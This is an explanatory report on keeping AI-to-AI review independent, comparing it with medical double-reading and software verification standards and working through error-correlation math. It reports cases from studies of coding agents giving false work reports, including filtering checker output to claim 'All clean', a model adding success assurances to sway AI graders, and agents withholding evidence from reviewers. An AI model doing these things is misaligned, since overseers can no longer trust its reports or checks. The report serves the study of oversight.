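# Preserving independent checks when AI systems review other AI systems

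## What an independent check is, and where AI systems now check one another

In an independent check, someone other than the maker of a piece of work examines it and forms their own view, and the maker cannot simply set aside the finding. Hospitals, accountants and software engineers have used such checks for decades. AI systems now perform them on one another, with one model writing a program or an answer and another deciding whether it is good enough.

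Most of these systems are agents, which are language models that run in a loop with tools. They can edit files, run commands or fill in web forms over many steps without a person approving each one. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) describes a "reduced-supervision paradox": agents are appealing because nobody has to watch them, but the less people watch an agent, the more they depend on the software around it to limit, record and check what it does.

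### The path of a verdict

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug and have the fix reviewed. The agent edits the code, then starts a second agent to look for mistakes. The second agent reads the changed files and finds that the fix fails for customers with no address on file. It sends this finding to the coding agent, which then reports to the developer. The second agent is the *reviewer*, and the coding agent is the *reviewed system*. The *verdict* is the reviewer's decision to accept or reject the work, with its reasons and any warnings.

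Common tools work this way. According to Anthropic's documentation for developers who build agents on Claude Code, its coding product, a helper agent normally starts with a fresh context and receives only a written prompt from the main agent. Only the helper's final message comes back, and the main agent "may summarize it in its own response". OpenAI's *Subagents* describes a similar design for Codex, a rival product, which waits for its helper agents to finish and then returns one consolidated response. So unless the developer arranges things differently, a main agent whose work is reviewed by a helper both writes the reviewer's instructions and reports the result.

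A review has five steps: the reviewer receives evidence, forms a judgement and delivers a verdict, then someone acts on it, and a record remains.

**Evidence.** The coding agent can mislead the reviewer by naming only some of the files it changed, or by leaving out a test that failed. A reviewer that can open the files itself can find some of what was left out, if it knows where to look. Every *handoff*, the passing of text or state from one agent to the next, often in summarised form, carries this risk, even when nobody intends harm. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) describes a case from tau2-bench, a test in which agents handle customer-service requests. The reviewer rejected a legitimate change to an order because the software had cut off the reviewer's evidence at 800 characters, before the order's status. Incomplete evidence can also lead to a wrong approval. In an example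 from *VeriCUA* (2026), which concerns agents that operate a computer, an agent recorded three clips when the user had asked for one video. Two AI reviewers approved the run, but a third, which read the device's own media store, found the extra clips.

Two numbers measure how well a reviewer judges. Its *catch rate* is the share of real errors that it flags, and its *precision* is the share of its flags that point to a real error. If ten of a hundred code changes contain an error, and a reviewer flags twelve changes, eight of them correctly, its catch rate is 80% (8 of 10) and its precision is 67% (8 of 12). The other four flags are *false alarms*.

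The reviewed system can pull the reviewer's judgement towards its own. One safeguard is *blinded review*, in which the reviewer has not seen an earlier reader's conclusion. Anthropic's kit also offers the reverse, a "fork", which copies the whole conversation so far, including the main agent's case for its own fix. The work under review may also contain persuasion. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) mentions Qwen-AgentWorld, where a model that predicts the output of software tools learned to add assurances of success to its predictions. The AI graders then gave it higher scores, although its accuracy had not improved.

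A reviewer that runs on the same model as the coding agent may overlook the same mistake, even if the agent does nothing to persuade it. *Error correlation* measures how much two reviewers tend to be wrong on the same items, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always together). A panel's *effective votes* are the number of fully independent reviewers that would provide as much information; five reviewers who always err together count as one vote. A *fixed-rule check*, such as a test, a parser or a proof checker, gives the same answer every time and involves no model's judgement, although the coding agent may still choose which tests to run.

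AI checkers sometimes fail to give a verdict. *Veritas* (2026) compares AI tools that write programs to check whether an agent has completed its task. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the verdicts from a tool called pi agreed best with the correct ones, but pi gave no verdict for 67 of 189 candidates. When missing verdicts were penalised like wrong ones, its score fell to 0.048, which is close to worthless.

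The damage a missing verdict does depends on how the surrounding software handles it. Software *fails open* if it treats a missing or unreadable verdict as approval, and *fails closed* if it treats one as refusal. *UserSWE* (2026), a test of coding agents in long conversations, fails closed by stopping the run if its second AI reviewer is unavailable. Anthropic's kit marks a helper's output as partial when the helper hits its turn limit, and never returns an error, such as a rate limit, as the helper's result. These precautions are sensible, but they protect the verdict only until it reaches the main agent, which could still report a firm rejection to the developer as "reviewed, with minor comments".

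**Action.** Even a verdict that arrives intact may not stop the action. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* compares several ways of handling a failed check on tau2-bench. Under one, the software records the failure and the agent's action goes ahead anyway. Under another, the agent has to try again, but if the new draft also fails, the last draft goes ahead. Only the strictest arrangement blocks the action after repeated failures, which makes the verdict *binding*, meaning that the reviewed system cannot choose to set it aside. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 6*, ranks a blocking gate above a separate reviewer that only advises, and generally ranks an agent that checks its own work last. This ranking is one researcher's reading of published designs, not a measurement. Wrong rejections are also binding under a blocking gate. The order change wrongly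 rejected because of the 800-character cut was handled under the strictest arrangement, and it never went through.

When a verdict is only advice, evaluators should measure *uptake*, which is how often a correct objection changes the work carried forward. Uptake can be zero. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which coding agents build other agents, Qwen3.6 built a web-research agent, and the AI grader reported finding no matching citations. One round later, Qwen3.6 called the agent complete and validated, and said all its citations resolved.

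The record that remains after a coding session is often the agent's own report. Yang and colleagues compared 435 such reports, from real sessions between developers and coding agents, with the logs of what the agents had done. In 162 reports (37%), they found at least one claim that the log contradicted or did not support. One agent ran a code checker, filtered the output down to lines containing "Checked", and reported "All clean"; a later run found a formatting error. Another agent reported that a new version was "deployed and healthy", but the healthy result came from the previous version.

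The 37% figure includes miscounts and overconfident explanations alongside genuine edits and tests, so it does not mean that agents fake a third of their work. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) describes a narrower test, in which 14 agent set-ups worked on small, artificial tasks that offered a shortcut which looked finished. Most set-ups never both took the shortcut and reported the job as done in any of 12 runs, and the worst two did so twice. The result may not carry over to long projects, but it suggests that overclaiming is much more common than faking work.

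Someone can catch either by using a log that the reviewed system did not write. When Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra both the report and the log, along with guidance on the usual kinds of false claim, it had a catch rate of 87% and a precision of 91%. With only a one-line request to find unfaithful claims, the same model had a catch rate of 60% and a precision of 79%. The log also has to be the right one. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises auditors to confirm that the accepted work and the record of its verification refer to the same unchangeable version. This check would have exposed the "deployed and healthy" claim. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends logs that reveal any tampering.

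### Three human practices

Other professions met these problems long before AI did, and three of their practices are useful for comparison.

In many breast-screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram. Some programmes hide the first reader's opinion from the second, and others show it. When the two disagree, the case goes to *arbitration*, where a third reader or a meeting settles it.

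A pathologist looks at tissue under a microscope and decides, for instance, whether it is cancerous. For a second opinion, another pathologist examines the same slides, perhaps because the case is difficult or the patient has moved to a different hospital for treatment. The second pathologist can often see the first one's report.

An outside auditor examines the accounts a company's managers have prepared, tests them against the underlying records, and gives the shareholders an opinion. The managers supply most of the evidence and the company pays the fee, but the managers cannot rewrite the opinion.

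### Independence in software verification standards

Software engineering has the most explicit definition of independence. The IEEE, an engineers' association, covers the checking of software in its standard 1012, whose current edition came out in 2025. An annex to the 2004 edition (IEEE, 2005) divides independence into three parts, and NASA's *IV&V Overview* uses the same three to explain the agency's own independent verification programme.

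*Technical* independence means that the people who check the software took no part in developing it and form their own understanding of the problem. They use their own test tools, or first make sure that any shared tool has no errors that could hide errors in the software.

*Managerial* independence means that a separate organisation is responsible for the check. That organisation decides which parts to examine, how and when. It sends its findings to the developers and their managers at the same time, without needing the developers' approval.

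*Financial* independence means that the developers do not control the checkers' budget, and so cannot starve an inconvenient review of money.

A 1993 report on Space Shuttle software from the National Academies, the American scientific advisory body, called independence the most misunderstood feature of such checking, and described it as freedom to work without interference or restraint. It is also a matter of degree. The IEEE lists five common arrangements:

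| Arrangement | Who checks | Technical | Managerial | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | A separate organisation | Rigorous | Rigorous | Rigorous |
| Modified | An organisation that the main contractor selects and that reports to it | Rigorous | Conditional | Rigorous |
| Integrated | A separate organisation working side by side with the developers | Conditional | Rigorous | Rigorous |
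| Internal | The developer's own staff, preferably not those who wrote the software | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
| Embedded | The developer's own staff, attending the same reviews as the developers | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |

The reviewer in the coding example would come near the bottom of this table. It has some technical independence, since it starts with a fresh context, but it may run on the same model and use the same tests. It has hardly any managerial independence, because the coding agent decides whether to call it, chooses what it looks at and receives the result first. It also has no budget of its own, because in Anthropic's kit a helper's spending counts towards the same total as the main agent's. If that total is capped, a coding agent that has used most of the allowance leaves little for the review.

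The comparison is loose because the IEEE was writing about organisations of people and had no reason to consider a developer and a checker that are copies of the same model.

### The kinds of AI review in use in 2026

The best public data on AI systems checking one another come from code review, because so much of it happens in the open on GitHub, where many software projects keep their code. A developer or an AI agent there submits a pull request, a proposed change that others can inspect before it becomes part of the program. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026) identified 2.83 million pull requests written by AI agents between January 2024 and April 2026 in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*. Of these, 248,641 (8.8%) had at least one review from an AI. The number of agent-written pull requests with an AI review rose from fewer than a hundred in the first quarter of 2025 to more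 than 80,000 in the third.

The reviewer was the same product as the author in 208,145 cases, more than four fifths of the total. A different product reviewed 45,269, and some pull requests had both kinds of review. These counts are lower bounds, because Selvanayagam and Ghaleb could only find agents that leave a recognisable signature. They also don't measure how independent the reviews were, since two products may run on the same model, one product may run several models, and a person may also have reviewed the change.

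Company statements suggest that AI code review is heavily used. Copilot, GitHub's AI assistant, accounts for more than one in five code reviews on the site, according to GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*. In August 2026 GitHub announced that Copilot could fully review pull requests from Copilot's own cloud agent, which had previously received a more limited review. OpenAI has written on its alignment blog that an AI reviewer automatically checks every pull request inside the company. But *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites research in which many AI-written pull requests received no review, and in which the people involved were often steering the agent rather than independently reviewing its code.

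AI systems also grade answers, both to score models on tests and to supply the feedback that trains them. Some graders are themselves reviewed. In *UserSWE*, one model judges a coding agent's work, and another compares each verdict with the evidence and can replace it before it takes effect.

A third use is approving actions before they run. The tau2-bench gates are an experimental example. In commercial use, Codex can send a request to exceed its normal permissions to a separate reviewer agent instead of a person. This reviewer has to decide before any damage is done, whereas a code reviewer usually need not, because a bad code change is easier to reverse than a sent email.

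The newest of these uses is probably checking research. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), a system for scientific work with AI agents, gives "audit agents" access to a project's saved checkpoints, memory files and version history. In their read-only form, these agents can trace where a finding came from but cannot alter the research, and they must base every claim on existing files. This deals with much of the evidence problem, because the auditor reads the files directly rather than relying on a summary from the agent that produced them.

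### How much of this independence is publicly visible

Shi and DiFranzo examined how much an outsider can learn about these arrangements from 63 public artifacts about agent systems, made up of 46 research papers and 17 other documents, such as technical documentation and governance frameworks. They recorded whether each artifact clearly showed a given safeguard, partly showed it, or left it unclear. Monitoring or traces of the agent's actions were clear in 37 of the 63. The independence of the validator, their word for the reviewer, was clear in only 4, partly shown in 36, unclear in 20, clearly absent in 2, and not applicable in 1.

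To count as clear, an artifact only had to show that the checker was separate from the part of the system that acts, or that it used a meaningfully different source of evidence. A second call to the same model did not automatically qualify. Most of the documents mentioned some form of testing, critics or judges but did not explain what separated these from the agent under review.

One person did the main coding, and no second coder tested the classifications. Shi and DiFranzo also chose the artifacts for their detail, so the sample does not represent agent systems in general, though one might have expected detailed documents to describe an independent reviewer more often. More importantly, the study measures only what is publicly visible. A company may run a well-separated reviewer and never describe it, and researchers writing about how agents use tools have little reason to discuss who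 checks the agents. The figure of four in 63 therefore measures disclosure, and the share of deployed systems with an independent reviewer could be a good deal higher.

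## How many more errors a second reader finds

Breast screening offers the clearest measurement of what a second reader adds, because the programmes are large and track cancers found later. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018) covers 99,013 consecutive mammograms from the south of the Netherlands. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the other's opinion. If either found something suspicious, the programme recalled the woman for further tests. The researchers then collected hospital reports on the recalled women for about two years.

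The first readers recalled 2,928 women, of whom 616 had cancer. The second readers recalled 612 women whom the first readers had passed as normal, and 82 of these had cancer. Second reading raised detection from 6.2 to 7.0 cancers per 1,000 screens and false alarms from 23.4 to 28.7. Of the 866 cancers known by the end of the follow-up, the first readers caught 71%, and the first and second readers together caught 81%.

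The second reader found 82 more cancers and raised 530 more false alarms, or about 6.5 false alarms for each extra cancer, compared with 3.8 for the first reader. One should expect a worse ratio, since everything that only the second reader flags is something another trained radiologist considered normal. The precision of the second reader's additional flags was 13%, which is hard to see in the overall precision because that fell only from 21.0% to 19.7%.

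Whether 6.5 false alarms for each extra cancer found is acceptable depends on how much harm a false alarm does and how much finding the cancer helps. Of the 530 women with a false alarm, 422 had only further scans and 108 had a biopsy. Of the invasive cancers that only the second reader flagged, 59% were of the lowest grade, compared with 40% of those the first reader flagged. Screening is meant to find cancers early, but some low-grade cancers would never have harmed the patient, as Coolen and colleagues acknowledge.

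They also point out that their first readers knew a colleague would look at the same images. Radiologists might read differently without a second reader, so one working alone may not achieve the same 71%.

### Three ways to combine two verdicts

The Dutch programme acted if either reader raised a flag. A programme can instead require both readers to raise one, or send disagreements to arbitration. An invented example shows that the choice matters a great deal.

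Suppose two reviewers check 1,000 code changes, of which 100 contain an error. Each reviewer flags 70 of the faulty changes and 40 of the sound ones. Both flag the same 60 faulty changes and 10 sound ones, and only one reviewer flags another 20 faulty changes and 60 sound ones. An arbiter looks at those 80 and rejects 15 faulty changes and 12 sound ones.

| Rule | Errors caught, of 100 | False alarms | Precision |
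|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer alone | 70 | 40 | 64% |
| Reject if either flags | 80 | 70 | 53% |
| Reject only if both flag | 60 | 10 | 86% |
| An arbiter settles disagreements | 75 | 22 | 77% |

If both reviewers must object before anything happens, the pair catches fewer errors than one reviewer alone. This rule suits settings where false alarms do a lot of harm, but it is a poor choice for a safety check. Arbitration does better than the lone reviewer in every column here, but only because the arbiter is fairly good. An arbiter who dismissed every disputed flag would produce the same results as the "both" rule, and one who upheld every disputed flag would produce the same results as the "either" rule.

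Real programmes show the same pattern. *Two systematic reviews to compare effects of double reading and computer-aided detection* (Taylor and Potts, 2008) combined 17 studies that compared double with single reading. Double reading generally increased both the number of cancers found and the number of women recalled. With arbitration, detection still rose, by between 2% and 15%, but recalls fell by 4% to 8%. The effect on recalls varied considerably between studies.

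*Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* (Elhakim, Stougaard and colleagues, 2023) is a more recent Danish study, much larger than most, of 257,671 mammograms from a programme with two blinded readers and an arbiter. The first reader caught 63.7% of cancers, and the whole process caught 73.9%. The share of healthy women who got a false alarm was 2.2% with the first reader alone and 2.1% with the whole process. The arbiter reviewed only 2.9% of the mammograms. The second reader was usually a senior radiologist and the arbiter was the most experienced one, so part of the gain probably comes from better readers rather than from more of them.

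An earlier Dutch study, *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening* (Duijm, Louwman and colleagues, 2009), compared eight radiologists across 106,093 screens and found that individual readers caught between 51.5% and 75.0% of the cancers. The two breast specialists among them found 25 of the 37 cancers that only a second reader detected. A programme that pairs readers at random gets the average benefit, and would do better to include a strong reader in every pair.

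The rule for handling disagreements made almost no difference to the catch rate in that programme. Discussing disagreements gave a catch rate of 68.6%, against 63.9% for a single reader. Referring every woman whom either radiologist flagged would have given 68.8%, with 25 referrals added to the 1,448. The two rates were close because the programme still referred a woman if even one radiologist wanted it after the discussion.

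Each extra cancer also came with fewer than three false alarms, a lower rate than in the later Dutch study. A single reader in the earlier programme referred only 1.2% of women, compared with 3.0% in the later one, and readers who refer few women produce few false alarms whether they work alone or in pairs. The second readers could see the first opinion, though they tried not to look before forming their own, so this study is weaker evidence about fully separate readings.

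### Second opinions that change a diagnosis and second opinions that correct it

A screening radiologist in effect answers yes or no, and it usually becomes clear later who was right. Pathologists choose among several diagnoses, and specialists may disagree for years about which is correct. A second opinion can therefore change a diagnosis without anyone knowing whether the new one is more accurate.

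Elmore, Tosteson and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluation of 12 strategies for obtaining second opinions to improve interpretation*, dealt with this by having three experienced pathologists agree in advance on a reference diagnosis for each of 240 breast biopsies. The diagnosis could be benign tissue, atypia (abnormal cells that are not cancer), cancer confined to the milk ducts, or invasive cancer. Another 115 pathologists then each read 60 of the cases alone, with one slide per case. The researchers simulated second opinions by combining these readings in every possible way, and used another pathologist's reading to settle any disagreement.

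Pathologists working alone disagreed with the reference diagnosis in 24.7% of readings. With a second opinion on every case, and a third reading where needed, the figure fell to 18.1%. It fell to 14.3% when all the readers were pathologists who saw at least ten breast biopsies a week. The researchers deliberately included many difficult cases, so these error rates are higher than in ordinary practice, but the comparison between strategies should still be informative.

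Second opinions did little good where pathologists already agreed. About two thirds of American pathology laboratories have a policy on second opinions, and most of those policies require one for a new diagnosis of invasive cancer. In the simulation, this policy reduced errors only from 24.7% to 23.9%, which could be chance. Single pathologists misread just 3.9% of the invasive cancers, so there was little left to correct. (A laboratory may still want the check, given how drastic the treatment is.)

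Seeking a second opinion on anything that looked like atypia or worse was more useful, cutting the share of benign biopsies with too serious a diagnosis from 12.9% to 6.0%. But this policy cannot help a patient whose first pathologist wrongly calls the tissue benign, because nobody looks again. Similarly, if a coding agent decides which of its changes need a review, nobody checks the ones it wrongly considers fine. Asking for help only when in doubt would also miss errors, since second opinions reduced errors even in cases that the first pathologist had not considered difficult, though by less.

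Single pathologists misclassified 52.2% of the atypia cases, and no second-opinion strategy brought this below 34%. Second opinions helped even less with moles and melanomas. *Assessment of Second-Opinion Strategies for Diagnoses of Cutaneous Melanocytic Lesions* reports that getting second opinions on every skin biopsy reduced misclassification from 47.9% to 44.8%. The rate of diagnoses that were too serious halved, from 6.3% to 3.1%, but the rate of diagnoses that were not serious enough stayed at about 42%. Another opinion does not correct the diagnosis if most pathologists underrate the same lesion.

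Studies of second opinions in hospitals usually have no reference diagnosis, so they count how often the second pathologist disagreed with the first. The results vary widely. *Diagnostic Differences in Expert Second-Opinion Consultation Cases at a Tertiary Sarcoma Center* reports major discrepancies in 25% of cases at a British centre for rare soft-tissue tumours. For diseases of the mouth and jaw, *The value of a specialized second-opinion pathological diagnosis* reports 43%, or 59 of 138 cases. *Relevance of minor discrepancies at second pathology review in gynaecological cancer* cites studies in which discrepancies changed the treatment in 0.6% to 13.5% of cases. Much of this variation must come from which cases doctors send for a second opinion and what each study counts as major.

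None of these figures is a rate of corrected errors. In the study of the mouth and jaw, the second opinion counted as the definitive diagnosis wherever the two seriously disagreed. The second pathologist was a specialist and may well have been right more often, but under this definition none of the specialist's diagnoses could count as an error.

A study that treats the second opinion as definitive can overstate how many errors a second reader corrects. In the data of Elmore and colleagues, two pathologists agreed on the same slide 70.4% of the time. If a second pathologist from the same group had overruled the first, nearly 30% of the diagnoses would have changed, and such a study would have counted every change as a correction. The average error rate would have stayed at 24.7%, though, because the second pathologist would on average have been no better than the first. Settling the disagreements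 with another independent reading lowered the error rate to 18.1%.

*Impact of review of histopathology specimens at a tertiary oncology hospital* describes a cancer hospital in eastern India where a colleague in the same department reviewed every major disagreement. Further tests can provide firmer evidence than a colleague's review. In *Repeat Breast Ultrasound Demonstrates Utility with Added Cancer Detection*, second readings of ultrasound scans from 400 patients differed from the first for 108 of them (27%), usually because the new reader wanted another scan. The repeat scans led to 27 recommendations for a biopsy, and the biopsies found nine additional cancers or affected lymph nodes. The other changes weren't necessarily mistakes, since a repeat scan can usefully rule something out, but the share of readings that changed is a very different measure of a second opinion's value from the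 number of extra cancers found.

The same distinction applies to AI reviewers. A log showing that the reviewer changed a third of the answers measures only how active the reviewer is. To learn whether the answers improved, someone has to compare both versions with a trustworthy reference.

### Whether the second reader should be another radiologist

A second reader finds more errors than one reader alone, but other uses of the same effort might find as many or more. In the earlier Dutch study, pairs of radiographers, the staff who take the mammograms, also read the images. According to Duijm and colleagues, one radiologist and a pair of radiographers would have caught 75.2% of cancers if a flag from any of them led to a referral, compared with 68.6% for two radiologists who discussed their disagreements. Referrals would have risen from 1.36% to 1.96% of women, so part of the gain comes from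 the looser referral rule.

Another candidate is computer-aided detection, an older kind of software that marks suspicious spots on a mammogram for the radiologist to accept or dismiss. A British trial called CADET II compared one reader using such software with two readers working without it. Guerriero, Gillan and colleagues (2011) explain in *Is computer aided detection (CAD) cost effective in screening mammography* that the great majority of the women had their mammograms read both ways, so the two methods can be compared on the same mammograms. When the two human readers disagreed, another reader or a pair of readers decided, according to NEJM Clinician.

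*Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading* (Azavedo, Zackrisson and colleagues, 2012) summarises results for 28,204 women. One reader using CAD found 7.02 cancers per 1,000 women, and two readers found 7.06. The single reader recalled more women, 3.9% compared with 3.4%.

With the software in place of the second reader, nearly the same number of cancers were found, but not all the same ones. Of the 227 cancers detected in all, both methods found 170. The other 57 split almost evenly between them, so each method missed more than two dozen cancers that the other caught.

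Azavedo and colleagues judged the evidence insufficient to call the two methods equivalent, because they had only this one trial of reasonable quality, its readers were all experienced, and its follow-up was incomplete. Taylor and Potts combined ten studies that compared a single reader with and without computer aids, and found no clear gain in detection and about 10% more recalls with the aids.

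The software also did not save money. Guerriero and colleagues estimated that dropping the second reader would save £1,176 of reading time per 1,000 women. In a large screening unit, the additional recalls would cost £764, and equipment and training would cost more than the remaining savings, leaving the unit £227 worse off. A radiologist needs only about a minute to read a mammogram, so a second reading costs little compared with the consequences of a false alarm. The comparison would be different for work that takes as long to check as to produce.

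Newer AI systems have done much better. In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or to the usual reading by two radiologists without AI. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report that screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI support and 73.8% without it. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of the women without cancer. Slightly fewer cancers surfaced between screenings in the AI group, 1.55 against 1.76 per 1,000 women, but that difference could be due to chance.

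*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) gives the underlying counts. Screening detected 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other group, with 772 and 765 false alarms respectively. The AI group therefore had 76 more cancers detected and seven more false alarms, and its radiologists did 44% fewer readings. The second reader in the Netherlands found a similar number of additional cancers and added 530 false alarms, although that comparison was with one reader rather than two.

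This is strong evidence that two radiologists are not always the best use of effort, but the trial's design means it is not evidence against independence. As Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, the AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. Among the first 40,000 or so women in the AI group, 92% had a single reader. The 7% with a score of 10 accounted for 208 of the 244 cancers found, so most of the cancers were in examinations assigned to two radiologists. When the AI failed to produce a score, the examination sensibly got the standard double reading.

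The radiologists could see the risk score for every examination. For scores of 8 to 10, they could also see the AI's marks on the image, but only after reading the image without the marks. They had instructions to recall the women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. In both groups, the second radiologist could see what the first had decided.

Hardly anyone in MASAI, then, gave an independent verdict. Lång and colleagues wanted the AI to influence the radiologists, and expected high scores to make them more willing to recall and low scores less willing. The trial shows that the scores, the marks and the better use of second readings together outperformed two radiologists who were not blinded to each other, but it cannot show how much each contributed. It also leaves open whether two blinded radiologists would have narrowed the gap, or whether the AI would have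 helped more if the radiologists had recorded a verdict before seeing its score. All the mammograms were read at one centre, mostly by experienced radiologists, and the trial tested only one AI system.

The design also lets one AI mistake weaken both human checks. If the AI gives a low score to a mammogram that shows cancer, the second reader is removed, and the low score leads the remaining reader to expect that there is probably nothing to find. The figures for cancers found between screenings suggest that this did no great harm in MASAI. An AI reviewer that decides which work gets a closer look would create the same weakness, and one less accurate than the AI in MASAI could do real damage.

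Another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, came closer to testing an independent AI reader because its radiologists did not see the AI's results, as *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* points out. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that one radiologist plus the AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists (with a margin of error from no difference to 9% more), while the AI alone found 2% fewer. Both results were within the trial's limit for being no worse than two radiologists.

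Based on simulations with past mammograms from five British screening services, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* likewise estimates that replacing the second reader with Google's AI would raise detection by 17.7% and cut reading time by 32%. When 12 sites ran the system on new cases without letting it affect patients' care, the researchers found that its threshold for flagging a case needed adjusting.

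Elhakim and colleagues simulated replacing the first reader with an AI. With its threshold set to give as few false alarms as that reader, the AI alone caught 58.6% of cancers, while the radiologist caught 63.7%. Yet the full process, with a human second reader and an arbiter, caught 74.6% with the AI and 73.9% without it, a difference that could be chance. The researchers simulated arbitration wherever the AI created a new disagreement. Still, the AI worked as well as the radiologist in the full process despite being clearly worse alone, partly because it flagged 109 of the cancers that later surfaced between screenings, while the radiologist flagged 39.

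## Why two reviewers miss the same errors

In the Dutch breast-screening programme that Coolen and colleagues studied, the first readers missed 250 of the 866 known cancers. The second readers, who had not seen the first opinion, found 82 of those 250, about a third. The first readers had caught 71% of all the cancers. If the second readers were equally good, and their misses had nothing to do with the first readers' misses, they should have found about 178. Blinding keeps one reader from swaying the other, but it cannot stop both from overlooking the same faint shadow. (Some of the 250 may not have shown on the mammogram at all, in which case no reader could have found them.)

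### The chance that both reviewers miss an error

Consider only work that really contains an error, and let pA and pB be the shares of these errors that reviewers A and B miss. Score a reviewer 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch. If the misses are unrelated, both reviewers miss a share pA·pB. Any excess over that share is the covariance of the two scores. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations, √(pA(1−pA)) and √(pB(1−pB)), gives the error correlation ρ. Rearranging gives the chance that both miss:

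P(both miss) = pA·pB + ρ·√(pA(1−pA)·pB(1−pB))

Suppose each reviewer misses 10% of errors. If their misses are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), 0.10 × 0.10 = 1% of errors get past both, so the second reviewer catches 90% of what the first missed. If ρ = 0.39, 0.01 + 0.39 × 0.09 = 4.5% get past both, and the second reviewer catches only about 55% of what the first missed. Each reviewer catches 90% of errors in both cases, so testing them separately would not reveal the difference.

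If two reviewers are equally good, the second catches a share (1 − p)(1 − ρ) of the errors the first misses, which is its ordinary catch rate reduced by the correlation. The Dutch figures give a ρ of about 0.54 if the second readers were as good as the first.

When two reviewers miss errors at different rates, a moderate correlation between their misses can be the highest possible. If one reviewer misses 10% of errors and the other misses 40%, ρ cannot rise above 0.41, and at that value the weaker reviewer misses every error the stronger one misses. A correlation therefore means little without both miss rates.

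Correlation also limits what a larger panel can add. Suppose n reviewers have the same error rate and every pair of them has the same correlation ρ. The variance of their average score is then 1 + (n − 1)ρ times what it would be for n unrelated reviewers, so the panel carries as much information as a smaller number of unrelated ones:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

As n grows, this number approaches but never exceeds 1/ρ. At ρ = 0.39, nine reviewers are equivalent to 2.2 independent votes, and a thousand are equivalent to fewer than 2.6. The second column below assumes each reviewer misses 10% of errors.

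| Error correlation | Share of the first reviewer's misses that a second catches | Effective votes of 3 | Effective votes of 9 | Ceiling for any number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 3.0 | 9.0 | none |
| 0.20 | 72% | 2.1 | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| 0.39 | 55% | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 0.56 | 40% | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Effective votes measure independence, not quality. A coin flipped for each item is uncorrelated with every reviewer, so adding coins to a panel raises its effective votes but makes its verdicts worse.

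### Twenty-seven programs that failed together

Engineers encountered this problem with ordinary programs before they encountered it with AI reviewers. In *N-version programming*, several teams separately write programs to the same specification, and the system runs them all and uses the majority's output. By the mid-1980s, the Airbus A310 had two separately written programs controlling its slats and flaps. Swedish State Railways also used two programs to control signals around Gothenburg, and the signals turned red if the programs disagreed. Such a system switches to a safe state on every error except one that both programs make, and its designers assumed that shared errors would be very rare.

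In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for an imaginary anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar points and 15 mostly geometric conditions whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 acceptance tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with those of another version they had good reason to trust.

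Of the 27 programs, 23 were right in more than 99.9% of cases, including six that never failed. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, when independent failures would have produced about 126, and in two cases eight programs failed at once. About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. Shared teaching did not explain these common faults, since in the preliminary analysis every one of them appeared at both universities.

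The shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the programs used. When checking whether three points lie on a line, more than one programmer forgot one of the two arrangements in which they do. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which an earlier project had already tested.

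Knight and Leveson cautioned that their result might not generalize, because students wrote the programs, which were short (327 to 1,004 lines) and all solved the same problem. They concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that it was useless. Some of the method's supporters attacked the experiment anyway, and the two later published *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

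### Why hard cases are enough

When Knight and Leveson asked their programmers which parts of the problem had given them the most trouble, the answers were surprisingly similar. This suggests that the programs may have failed together because some cases are hard for everyone, even without copying or common parts.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) sets out the mathematics, which goes back to work by Eckhardt and Lee on N-version programs. In this model, each reviewer's chance of missing an error depends on how difficult the error is. The share of errors that both miss is the product of their average miss rates plus the covariance of the two chances across all errors. If the same errors are hard for both reviewers, the covariance is positive.

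In an invented example, 90% of errors are easy and each reviewer misses 5% of them, while the other 10% are hard and each reviewer misses 55% of those. Each reviewer misses 10% of errors overall. For any given error, whether one reviewer misses it doesn't affect whether the other does. Yet both miss 0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.55² = 3.25% of errors rather than 0.1² = 1%, which corresponds to a ρ of 0.25. More than 90% of these shared misses are hard errors.

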